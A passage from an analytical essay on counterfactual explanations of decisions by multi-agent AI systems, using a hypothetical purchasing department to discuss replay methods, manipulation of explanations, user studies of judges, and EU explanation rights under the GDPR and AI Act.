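Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. Under this standard, researchers should test such a claim by restoring a state, changing only the part of the history that the claim is about, and continuing the same agent, or use a less demanding method that they have validated against such experiments. They should also report how faithful their replays are. For a claim about one run, that means how often unedited replays match the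 live run. For a claim about probabilities, it means whether restored and live runs give the same results within a margin chosen in advance.

If no one runs the alternative, a count of unsafe runs can make one route of attack look especially dangerous when the count mostly reflects how the benchmark was built. In one safety benchmark for AI agents, responses from online services delivered the attack in 84.9 percent of the runs that ended in unsafe behavior, but they also delivered it in 84.6 percent of the tasks that could be classified.

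An experimenter can change an agent's history by repairing its errors, attributing the same words to a different source, replacing it with harmless text of the same length, or inserting an error. Together, these changes can distinguish explanations that look the same in a log. For instance, if the agent does just as badly after reading harmless text of the same length, the errors in its history probably didn't cause the poor performance.

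Changing what an agent reads doesn't change what has already happened. If the engineer deleted every mention of the raised cut-off from the reviewers' messages, the cut-off would still be 70, so the replay would measure only the effect of telling the reviewers about it. To measure the effect of raising it, the engineer would have to start the replay from before the routine ran.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they examined, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and *Who&When Pro*, reports the kind of measurement they ask for. They haven't met this standard either, because they have designed a full study but not yet run it. Their demand still seems reasonable, since a board that pays for a replay should know whether its own department was what was replayed.

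### Following a change through the other agents

Much of a change's effect may come from how other agents respond to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) show how to measure that part in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In their example, a simulated clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overruled the assistant at step 10 and given a drug that raises blood pressure instead of putting the patient on a ventilator.

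To split this effect, the method keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the clinician and the assistant act from then on as they would have after the other treatment. This alone gives a 37.4 percent chance of success, or 45.6 percent of the total effect. The remaining 44.6 percentage points, or 54.4 percent, come from the treatment's influence on the patient's condition. The method can then use Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the assistant.

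The same approach could help explain a replay in which the department had never raised the cut-off. The supplier might stay because its score of 66 clears a cut-off of 65, or partly because other agents, with a longer list to check, scored or voted differently. Both would count toward the effect of the cut-off, but a board that wanted to change how its agents respond would be interested only in the second.

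Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on a model of how chance enters each step. They point out that several models can fit all the observations and still give different answers about what would have happened, so they have to add assumptions to choose among them. An exact replay could replace some of those assumptions with measurements, but only for the parts of the system that an engineer can restore.

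### Asking the agents what would have changed their answer

Asking the agents would take much less computation than running the alternative. The scoring agent might say that if two late shipments had arrived on time, it would have given the supplier 80 on delivery instead of 72, raising the supplier's average from 66 to 70. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) calls such a statement a self-generated counterfactual explanation, meaning a changed input that, according to the model, would have led it to a different output.

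This statement is easy to test, unlike one about an agent's motives. The board can edit the two shipping dates and have the agent score the supplier again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), whose subtitle calls these explanations unreliable, stresses that the test must be run in a new conversation. A model may be influenced by its first answer if that answer is still in context.

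*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the changes larger models propose are more likely to alter their own decisions. When a prompt guided models with a rationale, the proposed changes became smaller and closer to what people would have pointed to, but they altered the models' decisions less often. The study concludes that these explanations are useful evidence of what a model relies on, but do not give direct access to its reasoning.

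A director therefore can't judge an agent's statement about what it would have done by how sensible it sounds. Even a correct statement covers only the agent that made it. The scoring agent's claim that it would have given 80 may be correct, but it doesn't account for the routine, which would then have raised the cut-off again. To learn what would have happened to the supplier, the board has to replay the whole department, not just the agent.

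### What nobody can restore

If a replay keeps the supplier on the list and the department emails it an order, the real supplier can't give the reply it would have given then. Somebody has to write or simulate that reply, so the board is again imagining part of the alternative. The same problem arises with customers, markets and other organizations. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects and uses imitations. Canale and Soulis simulated their whole shop, and Shen and colleagues cut their agents off from the network. A replay of the purchasing department can show whether the supplier would have kept its place, but not whether it would have delivered on time afterward.

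Exact restoration can fail even inside a sealed system. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 74 percent of the runs they tried for their first agent, because some programs print values that change from one run to the next.

Models that run on another company's computers are harder still to restore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four replies they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched. Four replies are a very small sample, and the host may have ignored the seed. But providers also update and withdraw models, so a board that wants to replay last year's decisions would need a copy of last year's model, which usually means one with downloadable weights.

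Another objection to replaying groups, from Xia and colleagues, is that changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination, so repeated tests may not consistently identify the same cause. These later changes are partly a virtue, since a real organization would also have responded to the change. But they mean a group may need more replays than a single agent before a pattern emerges.

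Someone also has to choose what to change. In Canale and Soulis's test, two models that read the same failure chose the same step only 62 percent of the time, and one model asked twice repeated its choice 74 percent of the time. Testing every step of a long run takes many reruns, and testing every combination is infeasible. A board that tested the 5 to 0 vote by reversing one reviewer at a time would miss every combination that could have overturned it.

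Choosing which changes to try is easier in most of this research than it would be for a board, because a coding task or a refund has a correct result to aim for. No test shows whether dropping the supplier was a mistake. The board can still compare replays in which the supplier stays with replays in which it is dropped, but it has to decide which changes are worth trying. An engineer who edited only the shipping records could give the board accurate results for months without ever switching off the routine.

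## Can whoever supplies the explanation steer it?

Suppose the manager who installed the routine has to tell the board why the supplier lost its place. The manager could say that the supplier's price score was 8 points short, or that the department had raised the cut-off. Both statements are true, but the first will probably make a director think about the supplier, and the second about the manager.

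The manager can therefore mislead the board without writing anything false. There are at least four choices that affect where the board looks:

| What the manager chooses | To draw attention to the supplier | To draw attention to the department |
|---|---|---|
| The foil | a rival that scored 70 on price and stayed | the same supplier last year |
| What may vary | the supplier's two scores | the department's settings |
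| The distance measure | change relative to how much suppliers differ | cost to the company of making the change |
| Which true counterfactual to report | 8 more points on price | a cut-off of 66 |

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures changes by how much suppliers differ, which leaves out the cut-off. A measure based on cost favors changing the cut-off, since the company can change a number in its own software for almost nothing.

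Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a provider could steer an explanation with standard software. The provider can switch to another explanation method, change the method's settings or, if the method uses random numbers, rerun it until it produces an explanation the provider likes. They compare several methods on one applicant whom a model had refused credit. One method changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 recorded features, including sex.

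Having many explanations isn't always a problem. A company's data scientists who are debugging their own model can use all of them. The danger comes when the provider and the recipient want different things, as when a bank answers an applicant who suspects discrimination. A board and its purchasing department are supposed to be on the same side, but the manager may be worried about keeping a job. Goethals and colleagues call one such motive blame avoidance, and imagine a maker of self-driving cars that attributes an accident to human error when a design flaw also contributed. (These are scenarios, not documented cases.)

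Money is another possible motive. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, explore selling advertising space beside explanations. A rejected job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have led to an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course beside that explanation. A provider could then add unnecessary features to an explanation to earn more from advertisers.

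An explanation can also be one-sided without anyone intending it. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers chose among explanations by rules of thumb such as personal preference. If the department's software varied only the suppliers' scores, every report would describe something the supplier could have done better, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

### Explanation hacking

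Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare selective explanation with p-hacking, in which researchers keep collecting data or swapping variables until they get a statistically significant result. A counterfactual method can generate thousands of statements about a single decision, so somebody has to filter them, and that person can adjust the filter until it produces a statement they like. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking and think it is probably unique to counterfactual methods. That seems doubtful, because some other methods also give different answers on different runs.

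They are particularly worried about explanations that tell people what they could do to get a better result, which computer scientists call recourse. In their example, a fire spreads quickly through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that violated safety regulations. The tenants ask why it spread. One answer is that it wouldn't have spread if the building had met the regulations. Another is that it wouldn't have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. Only the second answer describes something the tenants could have done, so a landlord who wanted to give them an actionable explanation would have to choose it.

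Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the example is silly, but it shows what they mean by the deflection of responsibility. Advice about what the recipient could change suggests that the recipient is the one who should change. In their more realistic case, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mostly because of age. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been 5 to 10 years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. The explanation about debt and income is more useful to someone who plans to apply again, but it hides the role of age, which might have given the applicant grounds for a complaint.

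Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that counterfactual explanations can give people a false impression of control over an algorithm, so that others hold them partly responsible for what it does to them. An algorithm that appears to give reasons may also attract blame that belongs to its designers. They infer this from earlier studies of how people assign blame, so it is more a plausible prediction than a finding.

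### Understanding or advice?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose an understanding-first view, on which explanations should aim at understanding a decision before they offer advice. They hold that understanding something means being able to answer important what-if questions about it and tell its core causes from its peripheral ones. For example, a ripe apple falls because its stem weakens and the Earth pulls on it. The Moon's pull makes a small difference, but someone who left it out would still understand why apples fall. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let the bank give the advice about debt, as long as it called the advice a recommendation and also told the applicant about age.

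There is a good case for putting advice first. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who disagree with the philosophers, argue that to make plans, people need to know how to reverse decisions that affect them. The 65-year-old may care more about getting the loan than about knowing why the bank refused it. Advice is also easier for applicants to test than the claim about age, because they cannot make themselves younger to check it. An applicant who pays off the debt, earns the extra income and is refused again knows that the advice was wrong or that the bank has changed its model.

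In the purchasing department, whether an explanation is actionable depends on who receives it. The supplier can improve its deliveries, while the board can lower the cut-off. A manager who tells the board only what the supplier could have done deflects responsibility in the way Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe, and gives the board nothing it can act on. An explanation the board could act on would have to mention the department's settings. Putting advice first is therefore less dangerous when the recipient is a principal with power over the organization.

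It isn't entirely safe, though. The manager could tell the directors that if they had checked the full list themselves, the supplier might have stayed. They could have done that, but the explanation is of little help to them.

The understanding-first view has its own difficulty, which is identifying the core. In the loan example, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh assume that age had the most weight and that being younger was also the smallest change. In the department, price and delivery have equal weight, and which change is smallest depends on the measure. They suggest, among other things, looking for features that matter across many people's explanations. Suppose ten suppliers lost their places and nine averaged between 65 and 70. A cut-off of 65 would have saved all nine, so the raised cut-off looks like the core. If nine had averaged below 65, the raised cut-off would have mattered for only one,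 and low scores would look like the core.

This is a sensible test, but the manager could influence it by choosing which quarters or suppliers to include. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people can also search selectively for explanations that aim at understanding, and that they have no worked-out method for finding the core. Their view gives the board a good reason to reject an explanation that lists only the supplier's shortcomings, but not a method for finding out what else belongs in it.

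### What robust explanations can prevent

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that someone can make a model's counterfactual explanations look fair when they are not. Many researchers have worked on making such explanations robust, so that a small change in circumstances doesn't overturn them, but most of this work addresses problems other than manipulation.

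*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 works on the subject. Of these, 18 concern whether advice still works after the owner retrains the model, and 3 whether it works under several equally good models. Another 9 deal with people who can't follow the advice exactly, such as an applicant told to earn £5,342.04 more. Only 5 concern whether similar people get similar explanations, the question closest to unfair steering. Robust advice often requires a larger change, though some robust methods have found smaller changes than ordinary methods do. None of the works tested its explanations on users.

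Similar people can get very different explanations even if nobody has tampered with anything. For example, a rule might reject orders of 100 to 200 units because they are too big for a van and too small for a truck. The smallest change that would get an order of 149 accepted is a cut to 99, but for an order of 151 it is an increase to 201. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, show that no method that reports only the closest counterfactual can avoid such jumps in every case. They propose reporting every change that is nearly as small as the smallest, which would show both customers both options. Because there can be a huge or even infinite number of these changes, they select a varied sample. In their experiments, this gave more consistent explanations than an established method for generating several counterfactuals.

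Newer methods offer firmer guarantees that advice will still work when models change. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that provably work across a range of models that fit the data almost equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys other methods for producing advice that should survive retraining, including on shifted data. Such guarantees would help a supplier that wants to rely on the advice next quarter.

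Robustness requirements do much less against a manager who selects explanations, because there can be many robust counterfactuals to choose from. The manager could even use robustness as an excuse for choosing a discouraging one. A delivery score of 90 would have saved the supplier at any cut-off up to 75, so it is more robust than a score of 80, but also more discouraging. Goethals and colleagues describe the general tactic, in which a provider gives easy-to-follow advice to applicants it wants and difficult advice to those it doesn't.

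### Are stated reasons harder to steer?

No one in the purchasing department had a reason for dropping this supplier, so any stated reason would be invented. To compare the two kinds of explanation fairly, suppose instead that a manager had deliberately removed the supplier. The manager might have two reasons, late deliveries and a friend at a rival company, but mention only the deliveries. The manager would have an incentive to leave out the friend, because research cited by Lima and colleagues shows that people blame someone less for acting on justifiable reasons and more for acting on improper ones.

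| What the board wants to check | "I dropped it for late deliveries" | "It would have stayed with 80 on delivery" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | find evidence of what the manager was thinking | change the score and rerun the rule |
| Does it leave something out? | look for signs of other motives | try other changes and see which also work |
| Who holds the evidence? | mostly the manager | anyone with the rule and the scores |

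A counterfactual is therefore easier to verify than a motive, at least when the board has the rule or can replay the department. Omissions are also easier to find, because the board can try changes that the manager never mentioned, whereas a motive that the manager never wrote down may leave no trace.

US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but still leaves them room to steer the explanation. According to Barocas and colleagues, lenders must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out a principal one. But they may state a reason as vaguely as "length of residence", without saying whether the applicant's residence was too short. The official guidance also lets a lender choose whether to compare the applicant with all applicants or only with those who barely passed.

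These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose suppliers just above the cut-off average 70 on price and 72 on delivery, while all suppliers together average 62 and 80. Compared with the suppliers that just passed, the supplier is 10 points short on price and level on delivery. Compared with all suppliers, it is 2 points short on price and 8 short on delivery. A manager could follow the guidance and name either price or delivery as the main reason.

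The legal approach does have one advantage. A duty to disclose every principal reason would require the bank in the loan example to mention age if age had been one of those reasons, whatever the bank said about debt.

### Safeguards against selective explanation

One safeguard is for the principal to pick the foil. For instance, a director who asks for a comparison with last year rules out price as an answer. This follows from Lipton's account of foils and takes almost no effort, but it is still only a proposal for preventing steering. It also depends on the director knowing that the supplier had the same scores last year. If the director asks only why the supplier was dropped rather than kept, the manager can still choose among several answers.

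Another is to fix the distance measure before anyone knows the outcome. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a bank that has refused a loan to a woman with a temporary job. If the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest features, the best of five candidates is that she would have received the loan if she had been a man and earned €3,000 more. A bank that wanted to avoid mentioning gender could look at the candidates and then announce a different but also reasonable measure, the smallest total distance with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best explanation would then be that she needed a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044 for the next best.

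Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that researchers "pre-register" the assumptions behind their methods and keep to them, even when the result is unwelcome. The cherry-picking paper recommends that industries agree on standards and that providers declare their random seeds in advance. Both proposals conflict with the view of Wachter and colleagues that the right distance measure depends on the case. A board could reduce the conflict by fixing one measure for each purpose, such as advising suppliers or correcting the department.

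Fixing a measure stops the manager from adapting it to each case, but the manager can still build in a permanent bias. If the board approved the MAD, every report would follow the approved procedure and still leave out the cut-off.

Disclosing the full set of counterfactuals would remove the choice of which to report, but the set may be far too long to read. Leofante and Potyka have tested a varied selection on datasets, though their aim was to make explanations consistent, not to guard against a provider with something to hide. Whoever defines "varied" also regains some control. A more practical rule for the purchasing department might be to report the smallest change that each party could have made, with a line each for the supplier, the people who set the cut-off and weights, and the reviewers. The cut-off would then appear in every report where it mattered.

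Finally, an independent party can run the test. Goethals and colleagues want mandatory outside audits and, in the meantime, a legal duty to disclose the method and its settings. The cherry-picking paper tried out such an audit on an invented provider, using real data and software. The provider ran a counterfactual method with ten random seeds and secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, marital status or family relationship. When he claimed to have chosen the smallest overall change, an auditor who reran the procedure could see he had passed over better explanations. When he claimed instead to have changed the fewest features, the first ten cases did not expose him, because many explanations tied. An audit of 100 cases would have exposed him in 8 of them.

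Auditors with less access have a harder task. The researchers also compared average results with and without the sensitive features in 100 pairs of runs. In 25 pairs, the runs that left those features out changed fewer features, so cherry-picked explanations don't reliably look worse. An auditor who has only the explanations, and can't rule out any model or method, can't detect cherry-picking at all. Knowing that the decision follows a simple rule helps a little. For example, if the department says it averages two scores but tells one supplier that a lower delivery score would have saved it, at least one of those statements is false.

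Even an auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other procedures first without disclosing them. The auditor can learn more by asking new questions. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) proposes a formal method for this, in which an investigator starts from a record of an algorithm's harmful decisions and works out what it would have done in other circumstances.

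The board's auditor would still have to think of changing the cut-off as well as the supplier's scores, and the manager would have to hand over the settings.

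## What does a principal lose by asking for differences instead of reasons?

Even if the manager hands over every setting and the board confirms that a cut-off of 65 would have kept the supplier on the list, a director could still ask whether the department was right to drop the supplier. The counterfactual doesn't answer that question, but a reason might have.

### What a reason can do

If a manager had removed the supplier for late deliveries, the board could judge that choice by asking whether the delays did any harm and whether they outweighed the supplier's merits. The board has much less to judge if it learns only that the supplier "would have stayed with 80 on delivery", because that shows how the rule works but not whether the rule is good.

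Stating a reason also commits the manager. If another supplier is just as late next year and the manager keeps it, the board can demand to know why. A counterfactual commits nobody. The statement about 80 on delivery remains true of this quarter even if the cut-off rises to 75 in the next. (The department could promise to honor it, but then the promise would create the commitment.)

A reason also gives other people something to dispute. The supplier could answer a reason by saying that its shipments were late because the company kept changing its orders, but it could respond to the counterfactual only by checking the arithmetic.

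Philosophers who defend a right to explanation appeal to benefits like these, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reviews several of their arguments. Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on informed self-advocacy, and she thinks the ability to contest decisions is central to it. Binns holds that public institutions must be able to justify their rules and decisions by principles that citizens share. Dishaw argues that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. This is the hardest of these demands to meet when nobody made the decision.

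### Making up a reason afterward

If the board insists on a reason for dropping the supplier, somebody will have to invent one, probably the poor price score. The invented reason might still be useful. A manager who publicly gives late deliveries as the reason is then committed to it, even if the real motive was to help a friend at a rival company, and the department might be committed to its invented reason in the same way.

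An invented reason has no influence on what the department does next. Suppose the manager tells the board that the supplier lost its place because it scored only 60 on price. If a rival with the same price score kept its place, the board would notice the inconsistency, and the manager would have to admit that the rule never disqualified a supplier for scoring 60 on price. The routine would go on raising the cut-off to keep the list short, whatever the board had been told. The claim about the cut-off is less satisfying, but the board can test it by rerunning the rule at 65.

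One way to get a real reason is to have someone decide now. A director could look at the supplier's record and either restore the supplier or confirm its removal. The director's reason wouldn't explain why the supplier originally lost its place, but the board could judge it and hold the director to it, and the supplier could dispute it. Doing this for every outcome would defeat the purpose of automating the department, so it makes most sense when somebody complains.

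### Reasons for the rule, differences for the outcome

Even when no one chose the outcome, someone usually chose the arrangement that produced it. Someone installed the routine, gave price and delivery equal weight, and handed the work to AI agents, much as the dean chose to refer a question to a committee. The board can ask these people for their reasons, and ask for differences only when it wants to explain a particular outcome.

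Suppose the company installed the routine because it costs money to inspect each approved supplier every year. The board can use that reason to decide whether the saving is worth it, but the reason alone doesn't show that the routine caused this supplier to lose its place. The change in the cut-off from 65 to 70 does show that, though it doesn't help the board judge whether short lists are a good idea.

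With both the difference and the reason for the rule, the board can also ask whether that reason covers this case. If the supplier has an outside certificate and so needs no inspection, dropping the supplier saved nothing. Whoever installed the routine would probably agree that it shouldn't have removed this supplier.

The compromise fails if nobody chose the rule either. The equal weights might have been a default in the software, or an agent might have set up the routine by itself while tidying the list. Even if someone chose each rule, nobody may have chosen the combination. The person who decided to send the reviewers a list without the dropped names may never have heard of the routine. The board can then ask why nobody checked how the rules worked together, but nobody may have been responsible for checking.

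### Three purposes of an explanation

Huang and Grote separate three things people want from explanations of automated decisions:

| Purpose | What it concerns | In the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | whether it is defensible to use the system at all | is this rule a sensible way to choose suppliers? |
| Recourse | how to get a better decision in the future | how many more points does the supplier need? |
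| Contestability | grounds for demanding that someone revoke a past decision | did a wrong score cost the supplier its place? |

Justification, as they use the word, depends mostly on how the system performs overall, so a single decision can't establish it. It also depends on whether the system measures the right thing. In a well-known case they mention, health costs were a poor stand-in for health needs. The average of two scores could likewise be a poor measure of a supplier's value to the company.

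They treat recourse as cooperative, because someone who asks for advice usually accepts that the decision was sound, and contesting a decision as adversarial, because the person suspects a mistake that the institution may prefer to hide. The two also need different counterfactuals, because useful advice mentions things people can change, while a complaint of discrimination typically rests on things they can't, such as race or age.

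Huang and Grote require the evidence for contesting a decision to show only a serious possibility of error, enough to justify a review, rather than prove that the decision was wrong.

### Which mistakes does a counterfactual expose?

Counterfactuals are good at exposing discrimination, though they may not prove it alone. Huang and Grote give the example of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who sued over the use of personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. His case depends on the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also has to show that his condition lowered the result and that it has little bearing on the job. If the hiring rule had used race directly, the counterfactual might have been enough.

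The change that gives someone grounds for complaint doesn't have to be the smallest one that would have altered the outcome. Suppose Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, but would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he can complain about race even if the extra year is the smaller change by some measure. They also think Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal to explain the main reason for a decision gives people too little to contest the decision with, because race can be a ground for complaint without being the main factor.

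Counterfactuals can also help someone show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them, but only if that person knows enough about the subject. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted it if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. To see this from the counterfactual, he has to know about iron, anemia and thalassemia.

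Differences are a poor way to find errors in data. Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would discover the error if the bank told her what ratio it would have approved and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might report some other change, and then she would miss the error. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The purchasing department could do the same with the supplier's shipping dates.

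In the cases of discrimination and poor fit, the counterfactual shows a problem only when combined with a view about what should matter. Behm's employers shouldn't reject people for an irrelevant illness, and veganism shouldn't count against someone whose iron is high. The board needs such views too. The supplier would have stayed if fewer of its competitors had scored well, because the list would have been short enough for the routine to leave the cut-off at 65. That might be an ordinary result of competition or a defect in a list that is supposed to include every acceptable supplier. Another counterfactual can't settle which it is, so the board has to go back to the reasons for having the list.

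### Letting people ask their own questions

Even the counterfactuals that could reveal discrimination may be too many to report. With only two forbidden characteristics, race and sex, an institution would have to check a different race, a different sex, and both together, because a person might get the job only if both were different. Ten characteristics with two values each would require 1,023 checks.

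Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask about his personality test and then about his race. This makes selective explanation harder, because the institution no longer chooses the question. It also uses knowledge that only the affected person may have, such as past job reports showing that Behm's illness didn't affect his work.

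Huang and Grote acknowledge several drawbacks. Enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so they limit the number of questions. People then have to choose their questions well, and they often don't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who has an unexplained headache and can't think which recent change in their life might matter. A good doctor would know what to ask, so they suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could help people choose their questions. They also suggest publishing which features the model relies on most.

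Case workers cost money, and the information may include business secrets. People who learn how a model works can also change their data to get a better result, and those who are already privileged can do this more easily. Critics add that institutions without algorithms don't have to be this transparent. Huang and Grote reply that the alternatives, such as leaving oversight to independent experts, take away individuals' power to act for themselves. They leave open how much of a burden is acceptable.

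The proposal seems better suited to a board than to the people it was designed for, because a board can query its own department's scoring rule as often as it likes. It would need to limit only the questions that require replaying the whole department. Huang and Grote mention two strategies, testing the most likely explanations first or spreading questions across different kinds of factors. Spreading them is probably safer for a board that doesn't know how its department works, because a director who had never heard of the routine would not consider it a likely explanation. An internal auditor who knew the department could do the case worker's job.

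### What people do with counterfactuals

All this assumes that a person given a true and relevant counterfactual will use it. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with eight sitting state court judges in two US states, who averaged 16.4 years on the bench.

All eight judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It calculates risk scores from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and a separate table turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers invented defendants using 500 real cases from Iowa. For each one, the judge read the file and the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge single changes to the defendant's record that would have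 made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each, in sessions of about an hour.

At first the judges took the changes for facts. One judge saw a list of changes in each direction and asked which of them described the defendant. Another asked what a hypothetical pending charge was for. When the researchers explained that none of the changes had happened, the judges set the counterfactuals aside, because they had to decide about the actual defendant.

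The first four judges ignored the counterfactuals, and the researchers suspected that their own instructions were to blame. For the next four, they added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. Nearly all of these judges could explain the counterfactuals well, but they too ignored them once the cases began.

One judge did describe a use for the counterfactuals. If changing a single factor moved the recommendation by several levels, this judge would doubt the formula and ask how it worked. This is close to what the researchers had hoped for, since they wanted the counterfactuals to show how sensitive the formula was.

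Yacoby and colleagues don't think judges are bad at counterfactual reasoning. Law students learn to apply the but-for test to what a defendant did. The experiment instead changed the defendant's record, which the defendant could no longer affect, so the question was unlike the ones judges usually consider.

The study had only eight judges and one way of displaying the changes. The cases were also invented, and people don't always know what influences them. Still, the judges behaved so consistently that it would be unwise to assume directors would do better with the same kind of list. A director might read "if the supplier had scored 80" and later remember that the supplier did score 80.

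A board would probably find counterfactuals more useful than the judges did, for two reasons. The board can change the cut-off, whereas the judges had to decide about one defendant and could not change the formula. Also, "would the supplier have stayed if we hadn't raised the cut-off?" is about something the organization did, much like the questions judges learn to ask about defendants. If Yacoby and colleagues are right about the judges, directors should use counterfactuals about the department's actions more than counterfactuals about the supplier's scores. An experiment could test this by giving directors both kinds.

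More recent studies have mostly asked which explanations people prefer. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowdworkers chose among counterfactuals, and their choices matched those based on closeness to the original case only 63.81 percent of the time. A second study had 41 people consider realistic credit applications over two days. The researchers used it to build a two-stage model of how people choose, which predicted their preferences with 84.37 percent accuracy. For a board, this is a drawback of fixing one distance measure in advance to prevent manipulation, because the measure may often select an explanation that its readers wouldn't have chosen. (They might also prefer the explanation that flatters them, so preference isn't a good guide to what they ought to hear.)

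*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews user studies in which people generally found counterfactuals easier to act on than explanations that rank factors by importance, especially after bad news. But counterfactuals that didn't fit a person's needs could be worse than such rankings. People were also more satisfied when they could state their preferences, which somewhat supports letting them ask their own questions.

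In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 participants compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones in six scenes set in smart environments. Some counterfactuals were short and proposed a specific change that would resolve the situation. In scenes where nothing relevant could be changed, the two kinds of explanation served the same purpose and differed only in wording. A board with no power over its department might therefore gain little by asking for counterfactuals instead of causes.

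These studies mostly measured what people liked or thought they could act on. The judges' experiment is better evidence about use because it measured whether the explanations changed any decisions, and they didn't.

### What the law accepts as an explanation

European data protection law gives people a right to contest some outcomes that no human decided. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only in certain cases. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, that person can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human who intervenes can become the missing decider, like the director who reviews the supplier's removal. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

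In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what such information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good.

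The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. The Court added that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

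The Court cautiously endorsed counterfactual explanation as one possibility and left the decision to the Austrian court, so companies can't assume that any counterfactual will do. The judgment also includes something close to a contrastive explanation. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one the company had shown her, she would be entitled to an explanation of the difference.

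The Court requires an account of how the mechanism worked, so that people can understand the "reasons" for an automated decision before they contest it. These aren't reasons in the philosophers' sense, because no one had to have weighed considerations about this customer. The Court dealt separately with errors in the data, which people can check through their right to see the data. This fits Huang and Grote's advice about Aisha's mortgage.

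Companies can't cite trade secrets to refuse all explanation. They must give the information they claim is protected to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The European Union's AI Act has its own right to explanation, in Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organization bases on output from most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike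 Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. It doesn't mention counterfactuals, but saying whether the decision would have been the same without the system would be a natural way to explain the system's role. The consumer organization BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

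Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable, but it may have little to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those rules but not Article 86. For Annex III systems, the rules start on 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Under the amendment, systems already in use by that date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

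### From an individual to a board

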